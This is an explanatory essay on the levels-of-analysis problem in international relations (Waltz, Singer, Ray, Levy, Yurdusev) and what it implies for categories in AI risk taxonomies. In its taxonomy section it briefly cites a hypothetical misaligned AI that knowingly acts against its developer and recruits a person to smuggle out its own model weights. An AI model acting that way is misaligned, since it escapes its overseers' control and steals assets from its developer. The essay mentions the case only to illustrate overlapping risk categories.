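# The levels-of-analysis problem in international relations and its bearing on AI risk taxonomies

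## Levels of analysis and AI risk taxonomies

In international relations, a level of analysis is the scale at which a study looks for causes or describes what happens: a person, an organisation, a state, or the whole international system. Scholars needed the term because explanations of the same event, such as the outbreak of the First World War, can be at different levels. One kind of explanation for the war is a leader's character, for instance the German emperor Wilhelm II's craving for power or clumsiness at statecraft. In *Man, the State, and War*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1959) describes two others from the debates of the time. Most English liberals blamed the militarist and authoritarian character of the German state. A minority, most notably the writer G. Lowes Dickinson, held that no single state was guilty, because the international system, or the lack of one, often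 forced leaders to act with little regard for conventional morality. The states of Europe had no authority above them that could settle their quarrels or protect them from each other.

The parties to that debate were looking at much the same facts. Waltz argued that a closer look would not have settled it, because each side's idea of where causes lie determined which facts it picked out and how it interpreted them. He called such ideas images and sorted theories of war into three. In the first image, the important causes lie in human nature and behaviour, such as selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity. In the second, they lie in the internal make-up of states, as in the old liberal belief that despotisms start wars and self-governing peoples avoid them. In the third, they lie in the state system itself, specifically in anarchy, which in this field means the lack of a central government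 over states and not necessarily disorder. Under anarchy, even a state that prefers peace may attack a neighbour because it fears that the neighbour will be stronger in ten years and that nobody will restrain it then.

Waltz's third image, international anarchy, explains why war keeps recurring. It cannot explain why one state attacked another in a particular year, which depends on the other two images, individuals and states. Waltz compared war to bank robbery. Wanting a million dollars does not make a person rob a bank, but if the police grow weaker, more of the people who want money will rob banks. Explaining a given robbery still requires looking at the robber. Waltz called the missing restraint a permissive cause of war, and the acts of individuals and states its immediate causes.

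The diagnosis also limits the choice of remedy. If anarchy produces war, then improving people's characters will achieve little, much as a skilful appendectomy does little for a patient with infected tonsils. (Waltz adds the awkward possibility that both organs are infected.)

### Levels and units

Waltz thought of the scheme while cramming for an oral examination at Columbia University. In Halliday and Rosenberg's *Interview with Ken Waltz* (1998), he recalls finding that writers on international relations were talking past each other, because some placed the major causes with individuals, some with states and some with the system. Waltz first called these "levels of analysis", but explains in a 2001 preface that "image" seemed better because people who think in levels easily slip into treating the choice of level as a matter of taste.

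The older phrase still remained in use. In *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, Singer (1961) credited Waltz with a pioneering attempt but noted that it dealt only with the causes of war. Singer widened the discussion to international relations in general. An observer of world politics has a choice similar to that of someone observing a road, who can study the cars or the traffic jam, to take one of Singer's examples.

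The system level covers the whole set of interacting actors and how they are arranged. Researchers working at this level might ask how often coalitions form and dissolve, or how long a given distribution of power tends to last. The state level, which Singer also calls the national or sub-systemic level, covers the single state, with its institutions, goals and decisions. Here researchers can ask why two governments in similar positions chose differently. Textbooks now commonly add lower levels. E-International Relations' *Levels of Analysis in International Relations* adds an individual level and a group level, which covers people acting within parties, government bodies and interest groups.

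Researchers can study one event at several levels, but each level requires different evidence. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Levels of Analysis and the Changing Ambitions of a Discipline* uses the example of Germany's 2015 decision to open its borders to hundreds of thousands of refugees. At the system level, a researcher would gather economic indicators, figures on refugee flows and the attitudes of partner countries. At the individual level, the researcher would examine Chancellor Angela Merkel's statements, key decisions and ideological background. Both sets of evidence help explain the decision, but a researcher cannot learn about refugee flows from the evidence on Merkel.

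The unit of analysis is the entity whose behaviour or condition a study sets out to explain. In the refugee case the unit is Germany, whether the explanation is Merkel's convictions or pressure from abroad. Yurdusev, in *“Level of Analysis” and “Unit of Analysis”* (2007), distinguishes the level, which concerns how to study, from the unit, which concerns what to study. Many scholars have ignored this distinction, including Moul (1973), who used the two terms interchangeably and remarked that this was common in the field. The word "level" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the level of a cause or of the thing it explains, and these can differ.

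### What an AI risk taxonomy is for

An AI risk taxonomy sorts possible harms from artificial intelligence into named categories. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks, then organized them with two more taxonomies, one classifying them by origin and the other by effect.

Three categories recur in AI risk taxonomies, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) explain them in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Accident risk is the risk of harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, especially with malicious intent, as when a fraudster uses a synthetic voice for phishing. Structural risk arises from how AI shapes the incentives and environment of many actors, or from how these shape AI.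 For example, if better data processing let one nuclear power track another's hidden missiles, governments might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even without any accident or misuse.

Official documents use categories similar to these three. The second International AI Safety Report, backed by more than 30 nations and international organisations, uses the headings misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to a 2026 summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

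People build risk taxonomies for several purposes, and a taxonomy that serves one purpose well can serve another badly. The most basic purpose is to list the hazards so that nobody overlooks one. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) adapt the fault tree, a method from safety engineering in which the answers at each branching point exhaust the possibilities, so that the final categories together cover every case. They point out that a taxonomy can be exhaustive and still useless, for example if it sorts harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. They therefore judge a taxonomy by whether it helps people identify new risks or helpful interventions.

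Critch and Russell chose to sort by accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Assigning responsibility is a common aim. *Astra* (2026), a framework for assessing AI safety risks, names the end user as the responsible party when somebody makes a deepfake, and the AI system itself when the failure is intrinsic to the design. (The second label would help an engineer who is looking for the fault more than it would help a court.)

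Sometimes no single actor is primarily responsible for a harm. Critch and Russell give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from various companies interacted in a way that took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also divides risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, to find points at which to intervene, but it describes responsibility for its systemic category as spread across many actors and systems.

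Other taxonomies group risks by the countermeasures they need. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. It divides risks into four areas. In misuse, the user is the adversary, so the developer can restrict access to dangerous capabilities and monitor for abuse. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, so the developer needs better oversight in training and should then treat the system like an untrusted insider. The other two areas are mistakes, where the system does harm without realising it, and structural risks, which often require new norms or institutions.

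A label can also narrow the search for remedies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complain that analysts who think in terms of accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm: the person who abused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers or punishments for culprits, even where the chain of causes is much longer and policymakers could intervene earlier.

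Risks also differ in size. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) divides risk assessment into identification, which pinpoints the hazards, and analysis, which evaluates their likelihood and severity. Once analysts have both for each entry in a taxonomy, they will want to rank the entries, if only because nobody has the money to work on all of them at once.

Shah and colleagues do a little of this. They judge severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, so they leave mistakes out of their plan. They also leave out structural risks, but because an AI developer would find them much harder to address. They call structural risks "a much bigger category", apparently meaning that it contains many different problems, each of which may need its own approach. When they exclude this category, they don't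 judge how likely it is to cause severe harm, as they do for mistakes.

### Unlike entries in one table

A lack of data may not be the only reason for that missing judgement. A hacker who uses an AI system to help attack a power grid is one actor, and the attack is an event that either happens or does not. Pressure on many governments to escalate first is a condition of a group of actors, and it does harm by making certain events more likely. If a taxonomy's categories refer to different levels, it is unclear whether they can be listed side by side, compared in size, or added up.

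Listing asks the least. Nobody objects to a history of the First World War that covers both the emperor's temperament and the absence of any authority over states. The trouble starts with arithmetic. Suppose that analysts put the chance of some catastrophe over the next decade at 3 per cent from accidents and 4 per cent from structural pressures (both figures are invented). The total is 7 per cent only if no catastrophe belongs under both headings. Writing A for a catastrophe that counts as an accident and S for one with structural causes, the general rule is

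P(A or S) = P(A) + P(S) − P(A and S)

and the last term could be large. Imagine a company that cuts its testing short because a rival is about to release a similar product, and whose system then fails and kills people. The failure is an accident, the haste came from competition, and there is one set of victims. If every catastrophic accident had a history like that, the right total would be 4 per cent.

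Overlap is common and does not by itself prove that two categories sit at different levels. Shah and colleagues warn that their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Their example is a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. That case combines misuse with misalignment, and both concern what a particular agent does. An analyst with a decent estimate of the overlap could account for it using the formula above. A difference of level would be harder to handle, because the analyst would first have to know how a condition of the whole group changes what each member does, and the two percentages contain no information about that.

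Singer saw a similar difficulty in international relations, and argued that scholars cannot combine statements about the system with statements about single states until they have translated one kind into the terms of the other. Nobody appears to have published an application of that argument to AI risk taxonomies. The comparison is this report's own inference, and it could fail because Singer was writing about general claims about what states or systems tend to do. A category such as "misuse risk" is not a claim until somebody attaches a likelihood or a remedy to it. The difficulty may therefore apply to a taxonomy that assigns probabilities to its categories, but not to one used only as a checklist.

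## Singer's argument that statements at different levels cannot be added

Singer makes the argument about adding statements together only in the last two of his article's sixteen pages. Most of the rest compares studying world politics at the system level with studying it at the state level, so readers can easily take the whole article as advice on choosing between them. Onuf (1995), in *Levels*, puts the problem that way: "which level should we choose?"

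Singer complained that his colleagues chose their level of analysis without noticing. They had "roamed up and down the ladder of organizational complexity with remarkable abandon", writing about coalitions, pressure groups, social classes or individuals as the need arose. He called this "vertical drift". Most scholars tended to settle on the nation, but only because they found it comfortable. Singer thought the drift was one reason theory in the field developed so slowly.

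### Three demands on a model

Singer expects a model of international relations to describe events accurately, explain them and predict them. No model can describe events with complete accuracy, and he compares the difficulty to map-making. Every flat map distorts the nearly spherical earth somewhere. The Mercator projection exaggerates distances increasingly towards the poles, while a polar projection does so towards the equator. Both maps are useful as long as the reader knows where the distortion is. Someone building a model must likewise decide where distortion will do the least damage.

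Singer ranks explanation above description, and would give up some descriptive accuracy if it got in the way of a good explanation. He also wants explanations to be economical. He cites the political scientist Herbert McClosky, who complained that a well-known scheme for studying foreign-policy decisions had so many variables that no researcher could finish more than a few comparative studies in a lifetime. McClosky added that, until somebody specified how the variables were related, the scheme would remain a set of categories and "like any taxonomy, fairly limited in its utility".

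Singer thinks prediction demands the least of a model, though he knows that most people believe otherwise. Even people who have no idea how an engine works can predict that a slow car will speed up when the driver presses the accelerator. Similarly, it is fairly safe to predict that a state will answer a military attack in kind, but much harder to explain how its government reaches that decision.

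### What each level distorts

The system level is the only one that shows international relations as a whole. But Singer warns that people who work at this level tend to exaggerate the system's power over states and overlook the power of states over the system. Observers tend to credit whatever they study with more influence than it has, so those who study the system tend to see states as having little choice. This bias is avoidable, since a scholar could treat the system as a passive setting in which energetic states pursue their own ends.

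They also tend to treat states as alike. Singer's example is Hans Morgenthau, the most prominent theorist of the day, who assumed that statesmen "think and act in terms of interest defined as power". If power is defined narrowly, the assumption is a caricature, like the economist's man who cares only about money. If it is defined broadly, the scholar has to break the category down again, because states differ widely in what they consider to be in their interest. Either way, the state becomes a billiard ball, moved by outside forces regardless of what is inside it.

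A scholar who ignores what happens inside states can find correlations but has trouble establishing causes. Suppose that whenever one state grew quickly, its neighbours bought more weapons. The growth may have frightened them, or the same boom may have given every government in the region more money to spend. To find out, somebody would have to look inside the neighbouring governments. Singer says that researchers can speak only of correlation until they have investigated the main links in the causal chain, however persuasive their deduction. He does acknowledge that staying outside keeps the model simple and the research manageable.

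Scholars who work at the state level are tempted to exaggerate the differences between nations. Singer mentions what Waltz called the second-image fallacy, in which a scholar explains a nation's peaceful or warlike policy entirely by its domestic politics, economy or society. Such scholars also tend to attribute virtues to their own nation and vices to others. Singer accuses the main American textbooks published since 1945 of this bias, because they often described the world in terms of the American national interest and gave the Soviet Union too much attention.

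Studying single states also raises the question of what they want. At the system level, a scholar can ignore this question or assume that every state has the same goal. At the state level, the scholar has to explain how a government came to have its goals. Singer thinks that nations consciously pursue and plan for some ends, but that circumstances also push them towards outcomes they barely foresee or control.

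A further problem is whether to explain a state's behaviour by its actual circumstances or by its leaders' beliefs about them. Singer points out that a person who steps out of a tenth-storey window will fall whatever they believe about gravity, though their beliefs strongly influence whether they step out. Researchers who include beliefs need a reliable way to observe them. They must also decide whose beliefs to study, since officials have beliefs but a state has them only metaphorically.

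Singer had already discussed beliefs in *International Conflict: Three Levels of Analysis* (1960), his review of Waltz's book. He accepted Waltz's three levels and thought others, such as parties and classes, unnecessary, because those groups influence world politics mainly through the state. But he doubted that the system was the most important cause of war. He thought the key might be how decision-makers in each state perceive the system and respond to it. Singer also moved Morgenthau from Waltz's first image to the third. Morgenthau had traced the state of the world to forces in human nature, which sounds like the first image, but his whole theory was about how states behave within the state system. So it can be hard to tell which level even a single author is working at.

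In the 1961 article, Singer scores the two levels against his three demands as follows.

| Demand | System level | State level |
|---|---|---|
| Description | More complete, with less detail | More detailed, with a less coherent whole |
| Explanation | Weaker, mostly correlation | Stronger, because it shows how governments make policy |
| Prediction | About equal | About equal |

The state level has advantages, but it makes research more complicated. How useful each level is for prediction depends largely on who wants the prediction. A policy-maker usually wants to know how a particular country will react to a particular move, while a scholar is more likely to want predictions about the system or a whole class of countries.

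Singer does not choose one level over the other, which is a little surprising, since he puts explanation first and the state level is better for it. His reason is that scholars' interests change over time and they will change levels to suit them. He asks only that they choose a level before they begin each piece of research.

### The two pairs of propositions

Near the end, Singer imagines a reader who suspects that all this is "verbal gymnastics" and asks what difference the choice of level makes if both levels deal with the same wars, alliances and governments. He answers with two pairs of propositions.

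One pair of propositions is about conflict between great powers. The system-level proposition is that when two of the most powerful actors are in political conflict, the system tends strongly to bipolarise, or split into two camps. The state-level proposition is that a powerful actor in conflict with another of about equal strength tends to press its weaker neighbours to join its coalition.

The other pair of statements is about stability. The system-level statement is that a system with highly diffuse power is more stable than one in which states form well-defined coalitions. The state-level statement is that decision-makers who find it hard to sort other nations into friends and foes tend to behave more uniformly and moderately towards all of them.

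Singer's argument from these examples has several steps:

1. The two propositions in each pair concern the same general facts.
2. Each proposition, if true, is useful by itself.
3. Researchers verify the two by different intellectual operations.
4. The propositions belong to different frames of reference.
5. Therefore nobody can add them together to build up a growing body of generalisations. A "prior translation" from one level to the other has to come first.

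The third step contributes less than Singer seems to think. A researcher might check the proposition about bipolarisation by counting the camps in the whole system at different periods, and check the other proposition by looking at how particular powers treated their neighbours. But people often combine findings checked in different ways. Nobody sees a logical problem when a doctor combines a blood test with the patient's own account of the symptoms.

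Most of the weight is on the fourth step. Only a system can bipolarise, and only an actor can put pressure on a neighbour, so a conclusion about one does not carry over to the other. The same gap appears in any two statements of this form:

If A, then B.

If C, then D.

"If A, then B" and "if C, then D" do not together imply "if A, then D". Adding "if B, then C" makes the conclusion follow, and a translation between levels supplies this missing premise. Singer's propositions describe tendencies rather than strict rules, so combining them requires more than this, but they lack the same kind of connection.

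Singer's way of showing the gap is less convincing because it changes the subject as well as the level. He asks how useful it would be to merge the system-level proposition from one pair with the state-level proposition from the other. But statements at the same level can also fail to combine when their subjects differ. Suppose that island states spend heavily on their navies, and that governments facing an election put off tax rises. Both statements are about single states, yet no further conclusion follows from putting them together. The difference in level may therefore not be the reason Singer's two propositions don't combine.

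One of the crossed pairs does combine, with one added premise. The state-level proposition is that a power in conflict with an equal presses its weaker neighbours to join it. If that pressure usually works, such conflicts will produce well-defined coalitions. Singer's other system-level proposition is that a system with such coalitions is less stable than one with diffuse power. So a conflict between equals should leave the system less stable than diffuse power would have, which neither proposition implies by itself. The added premise may be false, but the example shows that translation can give scholars the accumulation that Singer wanted.

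### Three claims of different strength

Singer makes three claims about levels that are easily confused. One is a rule of method: "we cannot afford to shift our orientation in the midst of a study". A navigator who measured half of a voyage in inches on a Mercator map and half on a polar one, then added the two figures, would get a meaningless total. Singer does not object to using different levels in different studies, or to replacing one with another at a suitable moment, if the scholar knows what the change involves.

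Singer also claims that statements at the two levels do not accumulate, but he allows for a logical connection between them. Although he writes that such propositions "would defy theoretical integration", which on its own suggests that the levels can never be combined, he adds in the same sentence that one "may well be a corollary of the other", meaning that it may follow from the other with little extra work.

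The third claim, that a translation has to come first, turns "never" into "not yet". Nobody can add five miles to three kilometres as they stand, but this is no reason to think that distances can't be added. (The comparison flatters international relations. The number of kilometres in a mile is fixed, whereas a premise linking states to the system is a claim about the world, which could be false or could hold in one century and fail in the next.)

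Singer also writes, in his twenty-second footnote, that someone could conceivably develop a model that covers both levels without losing clarity or consistency. He thought nobody had done it yet, though Morton Kaplan's *System and Process in International Politics* (1957) seemed to him to come fairly close. Such a model would have to move between levels within a single study, so his rule against shifting levels is best understood as a rule against shifting unknowingly.

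Readers can easily miss how modest Singer's position is. Ray (2001), in *Integrating Levels of Analysis in World Politics*, contrasts Singer with Waltz by quoting Singer's lines about adding and about defying integration, but omits the next sentence, which is about translation.

### Translating great-power conflict

Singer never says what a translation consists of, and he doesn't work one out for either of his pairs. Trying it shows how much is missing. To derive bipolarisation from the fact that rival powers press their neighbours, a scholar would need at least these premises:

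1. The two rivals are about equally strong. The system-level proposition requires only that they be two of the most powerful actors, while the state-level one applies only to rivals near parity.
2. The pressure works. Weaker states mostly give in, and do not stay neutral or run to the other side for protection.
3. Nearly every state that matters is a weaker neighbour of one of the rivals. Otherwise a third great power could stay out, or gather a camp of its own.
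4. The coalitions last long enough to divide the system.

The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. Imagine ten weaker states, five beside each rival, and count the system as bipolar if at least eight of them join their powerful neighbour. (All the numbers here are invented.) If each state gives in with probability p, and each decides independently of the others, the chance of a bipolar system is

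P(at least 8 of 10 join) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

This comes to about 93 per cent when p is 0.9, but only about 38 per cent when p is 0.7. In the second case, each weaker state tends to give in, yet the system does not tend to bipolarise. A statement about what each state is likely to do can therefore be true while a statement about the system is false.

Real governments also do not decide independently. If weak states watch each other and follow the majority, the chance of a split could be well above 38 per cent, so the scholar needs another premise about how these states influence each other. The scholar is unlikely to find it in a study of how one power treats its neighbours.

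The fourth premise has failed at least partly in practice. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) classifies European history since 1919 by how power was distributed and how tightly states clustered into hostile camps. In the early 1950s Europe was bipolar in both respects. By the early 1970s the two superpowers still dominated, but the camps had loosened. This loosening was even clearer in trade and economic ties than in the alliances.

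### Translating stability

The two statements about stability can be connected only if diffuse power makes it hard for governments to tell friend from foe, and if moderate governments make the system stable.

The Second World War is a counterexample to the link between diffuse power and uncertainty about friends and foes. Wayman classes wartime Europe as multipolar in power because Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union depended on each other against Germany and its allies. Yet almost every important state belonged to one of two warring coalitions, so governments in both must have had little trouble identifying their enemies.

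The system-level proposition in this example also has a fault. Singer treats diffuse power and clustered alliances as opposites, but power and alliances can vary separately. Wayman examined the major powers from 1816 to 1965 and found that the two had opposite effects in the twentieth century. Wars tended to be smaller when two states held most of the power, but war was more likely when alliances formed two tight camps. The finding about power also held for the nineteenth century, but the one about alliances apparently did not. These are correlations, so Singer's warning applies to them. Still, they suggest that his proposition should be split in two before anybody tries to derive it from the behaviour of states.

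The link from moderate governments to a stable system depends partly on what "stable" means, which Singer's article doesn't define. It could mean that no large war breaks out, that no state comes to dominate the rest, or that most states survive. These can conflict, since states might fight a large war to stop one state from dominating the others.

Three years later, Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* that wars should become less frequent and less intense as a system moves from two poles towards many. Wayman summarises their two reasons. Both rest on how states behave towards each other, which is the sort of premise Singer's earlier article had asked for. With more poles, an enemy on one issue is often an ally on another, so lasting hatreds are less likely to develop. Each state also has to divide its attention among more rivals, which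 makes a runaway arms race between any two of them less likely.

Waltz also thought that governments in a multipolar system would have to divide their attention among many rivals, but he argued that this makes them more likely to miscalculate, and that miscalculation leads to war. The two sides agreed about the system and the burden it puts on governments, but their disagreement about how governments act under that burden was enough to reverse the prediction.

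Later researchers have tested such premises. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) summarises a theory in which each step is explicit. If several states are about equally powerful, strong outsiders could join a war and change its course, so a would-be attacker cannot be sure of winning. This uncertainty makes attackers cautious, because outsiders' reactions are hard to predict and the losses could be high. War should therefore be least likely when power is spread evenly among several states.

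This assumes that all would-be attackers are prudent, but some leaders like to gamble. In *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, Bueno de Mesquita (1978) assumed that decision-makers' attitudes to risk are normally distributed, so the same uncertainty could deter one government and tempt another. He also assumed that uncertainty comes from changes in the system's structure, not from the structure itself. In data on wars over a century and a half, he found no support for the hypotheses then in the literature and considerable support for his own. In the twentieth century, the occurrence and length of wars were closely linked to a tightening of the blocs. Wayman later criticised this study and others on polarity and war, so it does not settle the matter.

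The premises used to translate statements from one level to the other are worth arguing about, since changing them changes what a scholar should expect of the system. Singer establishes that some such premises are needed, but his article's only evidence that they are hard to find is the remark that nobody had yet built a satisfactory model of both levels. Research on democracy and war is a better guide to how hard they are to find, because scholars in that field have worked out a translation and tested it.

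### Why Waltz found it easier

Two years before Singer's article, Waltz ended *Man, the State, and War* by combining his three images. He argued that without the third, international anarchy, nobody can judge how important the forces in the other two are or predict their results. He saw no great difficulty in combining them and thought that statesmen did it all the time. In 1859 the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote to an Italian correspondent that England sympathised with the cause of Italian freedom but would not act, because Austria was the only ally it could count on if it had to fight France and Russia together. Mill combined a judgment about the rights of a people with one about the balance of power, and he evidently felt no need for a theory to connect them.

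Waltz had an easier task than Singer because he asked only why wars occur and looked for different kinds of causes. An account of war can name an ambitious king, a foolish assembly and the lack of any power above them without deriving one of these causes from another. Singer was trying to connect generalisations about two different things, the system and the state. Jack Levy and Ray object that his claim that statements at different levels cannot be added makes sense only if "level" means the level of the thing being explained.

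But once Waltz asked what would make the world more peaceful, he also needed premises about how states respond to each other. He argued that war does not necessarily become less likely when some states become more peaceful. As the Western democracies became more inclined to peace in the 1930s, Hitler became more belligerent. One major country's pacifism might help world peace or hasten the next great war, depending on what all the other states do and when.

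## Levels of causes and levels of things explained

Scholars now use "level of analysis" both for the places where Waltz looked for causes and for the entities that Singer wanted to explain. Ray thinks the shared name hides a fundamental difference. Bruce Russett and colleagues, for instance, define a level in their textbook as a point on a scale of size and complexity. They add that a level can refer to either the actors whose behaviour a scholar wants to explain or the influences on those actors.

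Ray finds that the name "levels of analysis" covers three problems. Scholars disagree about how much weight to give different kinds of causes, such as a leader's character and the balance of power. They are also unsure how a study of one entity, such as the state, bears on a study of another, such as the system. And they often start with an assumption about single actors, such as that every state wants security, and then have to work out what happens when many such actors interact.

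### One war and many wars

In July 1914 Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, and all three of Waltz's images can help explain why. Austria-Hungary's chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had urged war against Serbia for years. Its government ruled millions of South Slavs and feared that Serbia would draw them away. No authority above the two states could impose a settlement.

These are all causes of one decision, so a researcher can put them in one model. For many states over many years, the simplest version is

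chance of war(i, t) = a + b₁ leader(i, t) + b₂ state(i, t) + b₃ system(t)

where i is a state, t is a year, and the researcher estimates the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ from past cases. Ray says that combining levels in this sense is relatively simple. John Oneal and Russett did it when they used facts about each pair of states, together with facts about the whole system, to predict which pairs would get into military disputes. Researchers who work with statistics can then compare how strongly each cause is related to the outcome.

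The system term has a t but no i, because all states are in the same system in a given year. It can help to explain why war was more likely in some years than in others, but by itself it can't explain why Austria-Hungary attacked in 1914 and Sweden did not.

A scholar might instead ask why wars were frequent in a certain period. Imagine two periods with twenty states in each. In both periods five of the states have reckless leaders, and no state starts more than one war. (All the figures are invented.)

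| | Calm period | Violent period |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a reckless leader starts a war | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that any other leader starts a war | 2% | 8% |
| Expected wars started by the 5 reckless leaders | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Expected wars started by the 15 others | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Expected wars in total | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Recklessness is a good explanation of why a particular state went to war. In both periods a reckless leader is five times as likely as another leader to start a war, and reckless leaders start most of the wars. But recklessness doesn't explain why the violent period has four times as many wars, because both periods have the same number of reckless leaders, so something else must have raised the risk for everybody. A scholar who learned from studying single states that reckless leaders cause wars would be wrong to conclude that the violent period must have had more of them.

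The two questions even require different ways of counting. Twenty states could fight ten separate wars, two states in each, or one war all together. A researcher who counts states at war gets twenty in both cases, while one who counts wars gets ten in the first and one in the second. More generally, Ray writes in a footnote that when scholars move from one level to another, they are dealing with different variables, even if they use the same word for both.

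A cause and the thing it explains can therefore be at different levels. A cause inside one state can explain something about the whole system, as when the French Revolution led to more than twenty years of European wars. A condition of the whole system can also explain what one state does, as when a government arms itself because nobody else will protect it. The term "system-level explanation" could describe either case, so it is unclear unless the writer specifies whether the system is the cause or the thing explained.

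### What is left of Singer's claim

In 1998 Jack Levy remarked that Singer's claim works only for levels of the dependent variable, the thing being explained. Singer's own example supports this. Its two propositions about great-power conflict start from nearly the same cause, a quarrel between two strong powers. The effect in one is that the system splits into camps, and in the other that a power puts pressure on its neighbours.

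But Singer does not keep to this use throughout the article. When he warns that people who study the system exaggerate its power over states, he is talking about where causes lie. He also calls a nation's goals "both dependent and independent variables". A scholar can explain a policy by the government's goals and then explain the goals by something else, without leaving the state level. So Levy's reading fits the end of Singer's article better than the middle.

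Levy's remark narrows Singer's claim but does not refute it. It also shows that much of the later research that combines levels does not answer Singer. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, describes how scholars have shifted from asking which level matters most to building theories with several levels and examining how causes at different levels interact. In the invented figures above, for example, recklessness adds 8 percentage points to the risk of war in the calm period and 32 in the violent one, so its effect depends on the period. Discovering such an interaction would be progress in explaining why particular states go to war. But a researcher could add causes from every level and still explain only the behaviour of single states.

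### Why one model is not yet a theory

Ray warns in another footnote that even combining causes is "not so easy" to do in a coherent way that has a basis in theory. A model that includes a leader's temperament, the form of government and the number of great powers might fit the historical record well, but the researcher might still not know why those three belong together or how a change in one would affect the others.

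Ray proposes assuming that leaders want above all to stay in power. An election, a plot in the army and a foreign invasion can all remove leaders from office, so they have to weigh these threats against each other. The assumption gives a reason for including both domestic and international causes and suggests how they might combine. For example, a leader who expects to lose an election might take a risk abroad that a secure leader would avoid.

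The assumption is also part of the last of Ray's three problems, how to get from single actors to their interactions. Waltz had argued that political scientists should learn from economists, who he thought understood the difference between microeconomics and macroeconomics and managed well with separate theories of firms and markets. Ray looked at how economists had fared and found them less settled than Waltz supposed.

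Until the Great Depression, economists explained most things through the behaviour of individuals. John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936) put more weight on the economy as a whole. Paul Samuelson's 1948 textbook included both approaches in separate sections, neither of which covered the other's problems. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which mainstream Keynesian theory could not explain. Critics such as Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent then argued that macroeconomics was fundamentally flawed because it had no firm basis in microeconomics. By the 1990s many economists wanted to integrate the two.

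Theories of the firm had a similar history. Economists used to treat a firm as a black box in which everyone followed instructions, much as system-level theories treat states. Some became dissatisfied with this and began to study incentives inside the firm, such as those of a manager whose interests differ from the owners'. Their progress is encouraging for anyone who hopes to connect levels, but it came after economists had worked for decades with two largely unconnected theories.

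To connect levels, scholars usually have to simplify the actors. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz assumes that states seek to ensure their survival, and calls this "a radical simplification made for the sake of constructing a theory". Ray defends the practice because even simple assumptions have many implications once several actors respond to each other, and realistic ones would soon make the theory unmanageable. Scholars also use such an assumption to work out how states interact, rather than as a hypothesis about states, so it only has to be "true enough" for that purpose.

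Not everyone accepts this. Ray cites the economist Herbert Simon, who wanted researchers to test the assumptions in their models, and the political scientist Philip Schrodt, who called the persistent use of unsupported assumptions "symptomatic of sloth, not science".

Singer's translation needs premises about how states behave, so the dispute applies to it. A false but convenient premise might still lead to good predictions about the system, but that would have disappointed Singer, who ranked explanation above prediction. It is also hard to know in advance how close to true a premise must be. An assumption that is roughly right about each state can be badly wrong about the system, as in the invented example of ten weaker states choosing sides.

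### Levels, units and agents

The difference between causes and things explained is easy to confuse with the difference between levels and units. Yurdusev (1993, Turkish version 2007) criticises Singer for treating level and unit as the same. His own levels are degrees of abstraction. Asking what power is belongs to the philosophical level, studying power politics in general to the theoretical level, and studying the policies of particular great powers to the practical level. His units are the individual, the society or group, and humanity as a whole. A scholar can study any unit at any level.

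In this scheme, Waltz's three images are units, and so are Singer's state and system. Singer's translation would then connect two units, perhaps at the same level of abstraction. Even with this vocabulary, a conclusion about one unit does not carry over to the other without further premises. The vocabulary does help avoid a different mistake, that of discussing the concept of an international system and the Europe of 1815 as if they were equally abstract.

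Yurdusev also points out that a scholar can take the whole into account without making it the unit of analysis. Someone who studies one country's foreign policy can examine other countries' policies, or ask whether the system is bipolar, and still be explaining that country's policy.

In a definition closer to ordinary usage, a level is a social structure that a researcher examines for its effects on another structure, or on itself. The level is always the source of the effect and the unit of analysis is what is affected, so a structure is a level only in relation to some unit. In a study of how the alliance system affected Austria-Hungary, the system is the level and Austria-Hungary is the unit. If the same researcher then asks how Austria-Hungary's policy changed the alliance system, Austria-Hungary becomes the level and the system becomes the unit. This definition is tidy, but it no longer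 allows "level" to be used for Singer's main claim, because Singer was mostly concerned with differences between the things being explained.

People also often confuse the agent–structure problem with the question of levels. Agents are actors, such as officials or governments. The structure is the arrangement of actors and incentives that shapes what any one of them is likely to do. The problem is how agents and structure are related, including whether either could exist without the other. For example, a state is sovereign partly because other states treat it as sovereign, so it is hard to say what a sovereign state would be apart from its relations with them, and estimating b₃ in the formula would not settle that question.

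Martin Hollis and Steve Smith discussed both the levels-of-analysis problem and the agent–structure problem in their book *Explaining and Understanding International Relations* (1990). As Yurdusev summarises it, they proposed four levels (the system, the state, the bureaucracy and the individual) and three debates, each between one level and the next. Alexander Wendt, who had written about agents and structures in 1987, reviewed the book in 1991 and questioned how it related the two problems. In their reply, Hollis and Smith (1991) wrote that nobody settles the agent–structure problem by "deciding what proportions to put in the blender". In their view, agents and structures are hard to combine in any proportion, and proposed solutions rarely hold up for long. In *Levels of analysis vs. agents and structures* (1992), Wendt criticised them for, as he saw it, reducing the agent–structure problem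 to one of levels.

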